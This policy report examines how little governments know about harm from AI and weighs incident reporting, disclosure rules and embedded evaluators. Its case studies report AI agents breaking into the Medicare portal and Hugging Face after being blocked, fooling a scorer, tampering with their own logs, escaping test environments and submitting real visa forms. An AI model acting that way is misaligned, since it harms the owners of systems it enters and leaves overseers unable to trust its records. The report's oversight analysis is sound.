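# What governments know about harm from AI, and how they could find out without relying on developers

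## What do regulators not know about the harm AI causes, and why not?

Hospitals, banks, courts, employers and government agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work that affects people's health, money and legal rights. Governments are expected to keep that use safe, and several have begun to write laws for it, but they mostly lack basic facts: how often AI systems hurt people, which systems do it, in what settings, and whether the problem is growing. According to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform once in use, and policymakers and the public cannot get it. In 2026, the Australian government lacked information even about a break-in at its own website.

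### The Services Australia incident

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's universal health insurance programme, Medicare, has an old statistics portal where researchers look up aggregate figures such as spending. In June 2026 the US company OpenAI asked an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent tried other routes and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public page, with no account or password. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

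The main dates come from the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, where Anthony Albanese made the breach public. The rest comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June, but in Australia it was already the early morning of 19 June.

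| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
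| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI told no one in the Australian government for the first 83 of the 97 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed the breach itself. It found the breach while searching through billions of past agent runs, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. Without that break-in, it is hard to say when anyone would have looked. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

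The government is also partly to blame. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that its systems never raised an alarm, and that Albanese said the inquiry would examine why. The Australian National Audit Office has rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents only partly effective. But even a well-run agency would have had to rely on OpenAI to volunteer a full account. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that notifying was at their own discretion. The government has since proposed to make such reports compulsory.

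News accounts differ on how many systems the agent affected. iTnews wrote that other federal and state data repositories were also affected, but ministers gave a narrower account. Albanese named three more sites that the agent may have visited: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Victorian health department. His deputy, Richard Marles, called those visits "entirely normal" and said that the agent had seen only public information there, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the documents tabled in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. The best count is therefore one breach and at least one failed attempt.

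### What to call such events

OpenAI is the *developer* here, the company that builds and trains the model. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital, an employer or a government agency. These are usually different organisations, but in June OpenAI was both, because it was running its own model on its own task. Services Australia was neither. It had bought nothing from OpenAI for this purpose and had no contract under which it could demand an explanation.

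An *incident* is an event in which an AI system is alleged to have caused or contributed to harm. The definition includes allegations because somebody has to record the event before anyone has worked out the cause. *Realised harm* is injury, loss or a violation of rights that has already happened, as opposed to predicted harm. On the evidence so far, the Medicare breach involved little realised harm. The agent entered a government server without permission, but Albanese knew of no individual who had been affected, and Marles described the impact as relatively minor.

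A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example that Anthropic gave in October 2026. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's website and used the real form. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Some definitions of "incident" include near misses and others exclude them, so whether those 20 applications appear in an official record depends on the definition used.

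The last term is *emergent risk*, a risk that becomes visible only when a system is in real use and that earlier testing did not anticipate. The Medicare breach stretches this definition a little because OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the access happened during internal training and evaluation. But the agent was working on the open internet and accessed a real server that belonged to somebody else, so for the people affected, the system was in real use.

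### Why the information is missing

Governments have relied heavily on *pre-deployment testing*, meaning trials of a model before its release, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. These tests find many problems, but they cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model because nobody knows all the uses in advance. Other firms also change the model after its release, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a special purpose. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety features or made it easier to misuse. It also cites AI tools for legal research that sellers advertised as free of invented material, but that still made things up at high rates when asked the kinds of questions lawyers ask.

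In the summer of 2026, more incidents took AI operators by surprise. The UK's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told parliament of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents set up unintended channels and coordinated over several days. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

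But Narayan also said that ordinary security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. If that is right, the operators could have contained the behaviour without predicting exactly what it would be. This is a fair correction to the idea that AI is simply unpredictable, but it applies best to a laboratory, where a developer can cut a test environment off from the internet. It applies less well to a hospital's chat tool, which nobody can cut off from the hospital's patients.

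Once an AI system is in use, most of the evidence about it is in logs of what users typed, what the system produced and what it did next. Developers and deployers hold these logs. The result is an *information asymmetry*, in which one party knows more about a risk than the party that must judge it. Services Australia, for example, first learned of its own breach from a summary written by OpenAI. Gailmard and colleagues describe another case, from 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned that advanced AI could raise biosecurity risks. The evidence came from internal studies with experts in the field, but the company did not publish it, so officials could not tell whether the warning was too strong, too weak or about right.

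Deployers hold evidence that developers lack. A developer may see that its chatbot suggested a treatment, but only the hospital sees what happened to the patient. Some deployers, however, keep no useful record. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs one of the country's largest health systems, gave its clinical staff two generative AI chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat. The department's inspector general studied their use between October 2025 and February 2026. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the department could not identify which patient records staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and look for errors. The department had a feedback loop and a means to detect patterns for a third tool, a pilot system that drafts clinical notes, so the missing records for the chat tools were the result of a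 choice rather than a technical limit.

A duty to report can make a company disclose facts it is keeping to itself, but not facts that nobody wrote down, so a remedy would have to do more than require reporting.

Complaints from the public might tell regulators about some of these harms, as they do in many other fields, but people harmed by AI often cannot tell that it was involved. The UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised this problem in a report of September 2026, which the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) summarise in *AI & Human Rights*. The committee's example is an employer that uses AI to monitor a workplace and then disciplines someone on unfounded grounds. The employee may think the manager is unfair, and any complaint will be about the manager. Gailmard and colleagues list lawsuits with the same problem, over insurance claims that AI systems allegedly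 denied in error and over alleged price-fixing in rental housing. Patients and tenants can see the refused claim or the rent, but not the software involved. Victims of an abusive chatbot at least know what they were talking to, so that kind of harm is probably easier to notice than harm from a decision made out of sight.

Even a victim who knows that AI harmed them may have no regulator to complain to. Most countries divide safety among regulators by sector. In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration deals with AI in medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aircraft, but nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, a commentary written before the government proposed its new regulator. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians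 safe*, a chapter of the country's National AI Plan, each agency remains responsible for AI harms in its own field, and a new AI Safety Institute monitors risks and shares what it learns.

There is a good case for this arrangement, because an aviation regulator understands aircraft, while a single AI regulator would have to learn every industry from scratch. But when many industries use the same model, each regulator may see too few reports to recognise a fault in it. If a model misreads decimal points, a health regulator might receive one report of a wrong dose, a financial regulator one report of a wrong payment and an education department one complaint about a wrong mark. Each would look like an isolated slip, and only somebody who saw all three would suspect the model. A similar problem arose within a single government in the Medicare case. Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job includes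 monitoring AI harms, heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived.

Finally, regulators lack money and staff, which limits everything else they do. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Gailmard and colleagues compare that with a single $4 billion investment by Amazon in Anthropic, which was 400 times as large. When the White House told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, many gave the title to an official who already had another full-time job. Most state legislatures have no technical advisers of their own, though they have passed or proposed much of the US law on AI.

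Expertise alone does not solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, speech, October 2026). It is probably better placed than any comparable body to understand a report about a failing model, but it has no power to make anyone send one.

### Which obstacles would better information remove?

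Gailmard and colleagues argue that four obstacles hold back AI regulation in the United States: unknown risks, information asymmetries, the politics of regulation, and a lack of resources. They propose *adverse event reporting*, in which a public body collects structured reports of harmful events from companies, professionals and the public. They present it as a solution to some of these obstacles, but it helps with all four, though much more with some than with others.

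Companies know more about their AI products than regulators do because they build, test and run them. A duty to report incidents directly reduces this information asymmetry by giving regulators part of that knowledge. What companies publish now is a poor substitute. Publicly traded companies describe AI risks in their filings to investors, but in general terms with little technical detail, and some exaggerate how much AI they use in order to look advanced. Incident reports would at least describe actual events. But as with the Veterans Affairs hospitals, a company can report only what it has recorded.

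The paper divides unknown risks into two groups, and reports help much more with the first. "Known unknowns" are questions that people can already ask, such as how a given model will behave in an emergency ward. Enough reports from emergency wards will answer that. "Unknown unknowns" are abilities or uses that nobody has thought of. Reports can't make the first such event foreseeable, because they arrive only after it happens, but a reporting system may prevent the second or the hundredth, which matters a lot when a product has millions of users.

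Politics is harder to judge. Legislators often treat safety and innovation as competing goals. Companies lobby against binding rules, or for rules that would burden their competitors. In 2025 a bill before the US Congress at first contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though the final version did not. Gailmard and colleagues think that part of the deadlock comes from a shortage of facts, which leads legislators to rely on ideology instead. Events in Australia give this view some support. Less than seven weeks after Albanese announced the breach, his government had accepted every recommendation of a rapid review and promised a regulator, as the Associated Press reported in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said that they would welcome a law on reporting. But these were responses to a scandal, with a prime minister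 on television. A quarterly table of incidents would not create the same pressure, and it would not change any company's commercial interests.

Better information will not remove the lack of resources, and at first it makes the shortage worse, because someone has to read the reports. OpenAI's email went to a mailbox set up for such messages, at an agency with a security centre that operates around the clock, and nobody opened it for about 35 hours. However, licensing schemes and regular audits need staff and equipment before they produce anything, while a government can start a reporting system small and enlarge it, as the Stanford HAI brief proposes. Reports can also help an agency with six inspectors decide where to send them, so it can do more with a small budget.

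### The gap in the United Kingdom

The most direct attempt to list what one government did not know about harm from AI is *AI incident reporting* (Shaffer Shane, 2024), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit that studies extreme risks. The paper examines the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then in charge of AI policy. The department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014, but that figure cannot show how often incidents happen, because it depends on what newspapers find interesting.

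Shaffer Shane named four kinds of incident that the department would miss:

- failures of highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination or agents that act against their instructions;
- errors in the government's own use of AI, for instance a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits or wrongly marks an exam;
- misuse, such as the detected use of AI in a disinformation campaign or in work on biological weapons;
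- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, where users extend deep trust. His example is a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023.

The second item is the most telling because the government itself deployed the AI and its own citizens were at risk, yet the department in charge of AI policy had no system for learning about the failures. For the other three items, the government could argue that the facts were held privately. Some UK regulators collected some reports in their own fields, but Shaffer Shane judged that these would probably not capture the new kinds of harm from the most advanced models, so ministers would continue to learn about those harms from the news.

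He recommended that the government begin by reporting incidents in its own public services, perhaps by extending an existing standard under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. He also recommended that it ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were, and that the department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

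Two years later the UK has put money into part of the third step. In his September 2026 statement Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how the money would be split between them. The government's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice in August on using AI agents safely. After an incident of its own over the summer, the AI Security Institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, which was good practice and a useful precedent for a public body.

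All of this leans towards agents and cyber security, the subject of the summer's headlines. A team that responds to rogue agents is unlikely to hear of a wrongly stopped benefit or a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, which were also on the 2024 list. It also can't act on incidents that nobody reports to it, and little has changed in how incidents are reported. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's protections. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the disclosure of incidents. It had also heard that existing reporting arrangements remain fragmented, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the findings, *House of Commons Select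 Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs want legislation in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute.

The government has moved closer to them in its public statements. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four safeguards that he wants other countries to adopt. One is that developers should be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. For now, the safeguard is a request to companies and a proposal to other governments. As of December 2026, a British minister has no more legal right to hear about an AI failure from its developer than the 2024 study suggested.

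### What the ignorance costs

Harm can continue when nobody with the power to stop it knows about it. In the Medicare case, the portal had a security hole for at least 83 days that let anyone who found it run commands on a government server. The first intruder was an AI agent looking for spending figures, but a criminal could have come next, and Services Australia could not close a hole it did not know about. The harm to any person was slight, partly through luck and partly because the portal held little of interest.

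Social media is the larger precedent, since no law required the platforms to monitor or report harm systematically. The Stanford HAI brief argues that policymakers were largely unaware of the risks until crises, such as harm to users' mental health, forced them to react. By then, a great many people were using the products. AI products are spreading in the same way, for now under much the same conditions.

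Another risk is that officials take a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. Until September 2026, no AI agent was publicly known to have hacked a government website, but at least one had done so in June. In August, the public record would have supported an official who wrongly argued that such attacks were only theoretical.

Ignorance also produces bad rules, which partly hurt people whom AI would have helped. Gailmard and colleagues describe a "data vacuum" in which legislators cannot easily separate speculative fears from substantiated harms. Legislators may then restrict a useful product because of a danger that never appears, or pass a new law where an old one would do. US agencies already have considerable powers. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, and the road safety regulator can order or press for recalls of unsafe products, and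 the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive ones. Whether those powers are enough for AI depends on where the harm occurs, which regulators do not know.

Bad rules can also be too loose. Leaders in charge of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs put quick access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and compared generative AI to a search engine. The inspector general called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds documents while these tools compose new text from them. The department had no means of gathering evidence of harm to patients, so its leaders were not defying any.

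Rules can also follow whichever case becomes public. Australia's planned standards, as the government has described them, apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, and the main event behind them is a breach that the deputy prime minister called minor. The standards may well be worth having, but they would do little for a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI summary, if the fault lay in how the hospital used the tool. No minister has had to address such a case publicly, and if the hospital kept records like those at Veterans Affairs, nobody would know the harm had occurred.

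## Why is it not enough to rely on what AI developers choose to disclose?

A well-known result in economics suggests that regulators should not need to force companies to disclose information. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that buyers have reason to assume the worst about a product when its seller keeps quiet about its quality. Any seller with better news will therefore publish it. If this worked for AI, a government could leave disclosure to the market and assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

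### What silence reveals

Smith explains the result with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more show theirs to employers. The rest average 2.9, so employers assume that anyone who doesn't show an average has a 2.9. Every student above 2.9 then does better by showing theirs. The remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the students with the lowest averages have nothing to gain by showing them.

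Employers know that every student has grades, but an AI company may never have measured how often its product hurts people, and a regulator usually cannot check whether it has. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that this doubt is enough to stop the unravelling, because a company with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no results.

A simple example shows how much developers can hide. Suppose the harm from each company's product is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each company has measured that harm with probability *q*. A company that has measured it can publish the true figure or say nothing, and wants the regulator to think its product is as harmless as possible. It will therefore publish only results below some threshold *t*. A company whose result is exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying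 silent, so *t* must equal the average harm that the regulator infers from silence.

The silent companies are a mixture. A share 1 − *q* of all companies never measured anything, and their harm averages ½. A share *q*(1 − *t*) found harm above *t*, and theirs averages (1 + *t*)/2. The average for the whole silent group is therefore

*t* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q*(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *t*)]

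This simplifies to *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, which gives

*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

In a group of 100 companies with *q* = 0.75, *t* is 2/3. Of the 75 companies that have measured their harm, 50 publish their results and 25 hide them. The other 25 have nothing to publish. The regulator sees 50 silent companies and infers a harm of 0.67 for each, which is correct on average. But the 25 companies hiding results average 0.83, and the 25 that never measured average 0.50. Because the regulator cannot tell them apart, it is too lenient with the first 25 and too harsh on the others.

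| Chance that a company has measured (*q*) | Companies stay silent above (*t*) | Companies hiding a result, out of 100 | Average harm they hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 21 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 22 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | none |

In this model, hiding gets worse as more companies measure harm, until three-quarters of them have done so, and even at 90% it has hardly fallen. Companies disclose in full only when the regulator knows that every company has measured. A rule requiring all companies to measure harm would therefore achieve much of what a rule requiring them to publish their results would.

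Developers keep logs of what their models do, but they learn about harm from the logs only if somebody looks for it, so *q* is not necessarily close to 1. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs could not trace its AI-written patient records. Because organisations often do lack figures on harm, one that has them can plausibly claim that it doesn't.

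A company may also stay silent when everyone knows it has measured the harm, if publishing the result would hurt its business, perhaps because its rivals would learn something. Robert Verrecchia added this kind of loss to the theory in 1983. On the same scale, a company that loses 0.1 by publishing will not disclose any harm above 0.8.

These simple models assume that companies never lie, and they reduce harm to a single number, whereas a real company can also choose which harms to look for. They are also too pessimistic in one respect, because managers often do publish bad news, as Smith notes, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. How much AI developers publish therefore needs to be checked.

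### What developers publish about harm

The most systematic check of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mainly US university researchers has compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which many products can run. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The drop may overstate the decline, because the team replaced or rewrote all but nine of the questions and made several of them harder. A simpler sign of decline is that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

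Companies scored well on the rules they set for users, averaging 69% for acceptable use policies, but much worse on what happens after release.

| Company | Data on use | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
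| Average of all 13 companies | 25% | 29% | 43% |

A regulator would learn little about harm even from a perfect score. The seven questions on impact cover which products use the model, how many users they have, who the largest corporate and government customers are, and whether the company has assessed the benefits. None covers how many people the model has hurt. Two of the questions on monitoring are more relevant to harm, since they cover whether the company discloses major security incidents and misuse.

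A company can also score highly while lacking information, because the team gives it credit for saying what it lacks and naming who holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, both disclosed that they lack key information from those customers about how people use their models. No company published detailed statistics on how much its models were used, so outsiders could not have used a count of incidents to calculate a rate.

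The reports that companies publish alongside new models have a similar bias. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest this is partly commercial, since results on capability help to sell a model while results on risk may help somebody sue. Companies also sometimes publish their reports late or not at all. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

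A developer's public report may also leave out material that outside reviewers see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages the company had removed from the public version.

The Index scored models that were current in May 2025, and some companies have since improved. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 providers and draws on more than 150 papers, websites and reports. It found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing information about use. Progress in sharing information about incidents and policy breaches was moderate among the leaders and limited among the other providers. Providers report sexual abuse images of children, but the public still cannot tell how common other kinds of misuse are or how often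 serious incidents happen.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the intrusion took place between 9 and 13 July, and the public learned about it in stages over the next six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who published | What became public | What stayed undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
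| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had reached internal datasets and credentials | Which model it was, and who was running it |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents ran on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one | When OpenAI had noticed, and whether there were other victims |
| Late July | Hugging Face | A detailed technical timeline of the attack | Most of OpenAI's side of the story |
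| 28 July | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype; agents had also entered accounts on four other services | The names of the four services |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report, with dates for its own detection and response | The exact instructions given to the agents |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group | A 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved | Most events outside 7 to 13 July |

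Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how little a victim can learn alone. The company had logged more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and analysed them with AI, but still did not know which model was responsible. It wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open one that anyone can download.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July started an investigation, and staff linked the alert to the break-in the next day. OpenAI disclosed this publicly a day later, on 21 July, although California's law on reporting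 AI incidents did not cover the event.

The first statement was still incomplete in ways that favoured the company. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. A week later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date among the open questions. Only the August report made clear that the alert came three days after the victim's own announcement. The report also revealed that a team inside OpenAI had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, three months before the public learned of it, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood its significance.

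The outside investigators also changed the account of what the agents were trying to do. In July, OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. As part of that effort, the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, which are the main evidence investigators have in any later inquiry.

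But OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the days when OpenAI found out what its agents had done, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own report to learn how the company acted.

When the August reports appeared, OpenAI's security team had already recorded the Medicare breach, but OpenAI took about two more weeks to tell the Australian government. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Hugging Face, the other victim, had published its findings and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so a long silence would have been risky. These cases fit the theory that a company discloses sooner when others would realize it was withholding information, though two cases cannot establish a pattern.

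Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases remain unpublished. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two lists differ in scope, and neither can be checked against a complete public record because none exists.

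### The developers' case for discretion

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Users tell chatbots about their health, their families and their crimes, so giving those conversations to outsiders would itself cause harm. Some security details would help attackers. OpenAI did not name the four other services in July, but it said it would notify their owners directly, and it told the software's maker about the flaw its agents had exploited. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic considers details of its training and computing power commercially sensitive, and fears leaks because outside evaluators may also work for its rivals.

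Developers can also point out that some harms are visible only in their own data. OpenAI's estimates of how many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide, for example, could only have come from its own conversations. If counting such cases exposes a company to lawsuits it would avoid by not counting, other companies will have less reason to count. A badly designed disclosure rule could therefore leave governments knowing less than before.

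Privacy is a weak reason for withholding totals. Partnership on AI concluded that providers hosting their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy, and Anthropic has published findings drawn from a million consumer conversations. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, but Wan and colleagues found that both disclose how they protect their models from theft. The trade-secret argument is harder to dismiss. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 on the Index shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM may have less to lose than a company competing to build the most advanced model.

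Most of these objections are to publication, and they are weaker against telling a regulator in confidence. The public cannot check what a regulator does with confidential reports, but such reports would have been enough to let Services Australia close the hole in its portal.

### Compulsory information orders

A government that distrusts voluntary disclosure can order companies to answer questions. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots, which act as a friend or confidant to the user. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, what they do with personal information, and how they measure, test and monitor harm before and after release, especially harm to children. The FTC used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets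 it demand written answers for a study without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

Such an order addresses the problem that Dye identified, because a company that has measured a harm must say so and can no longer be mistaken for one that hasn't. In the example with 100 companies, their answers would separate the 25 that are hiding results from the 25 that have none, even before the regulator asked for any figures. The order also addresses part of the developers' case, because the law restricts the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it collects this way.

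Ordering companies to answer questions works less well as a source of regular information. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024, almost four years later. Several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time. The answers describe a company's practices when it replies, so they would not reveal an incident the following month. The agency also has to know what to ask, and in July 2026 nobody outside OpenAI would have thought to ask whether its test agents had visited an Australian health portal. The answer "we do not monitor this" is still useful if the regulator can then require monitoring.

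### Assessors inside the companies

The newer remedy is to put outside experts inside the company, where they can look for problems that nobody has thought to ask about. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that third-party assessment protects against blind spots. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

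How much the public benefits from these arrangements depends on what the assessors are allowed to publish. The terms below come from METR (2026), for its test in June; Redwood Research, for the Hugging Face investigation; two CNA articles, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*; and Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

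| Work in 2026 | What the developer could cut | What the assessors could say about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text | METR disclosed that they had this power |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important |
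| METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | They could not disclose the redactions independently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | METR can dispute cuts in public without revealing the content |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how the cuts weaken its conclusions |

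The terms have improved a good deal since June. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR's six staff have offices and company hardware, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval before it publishes.

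Even a narrow right to redact can let a developer withhold a lot of evidence. In November METR published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers got a useful independent judgement, but they have to take much of the reasoning behind it on trust.

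OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff.

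Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, but for now an employee with something awkward to report has to expect that management will hear about the conversation.

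Lack of time also limits what assessors can find. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The companies also choose their assessors and can decline to renew an agreement. A bank can do neither with its government examiners, although Anthropic has compared the assessors in its own scheme to bank examiners.

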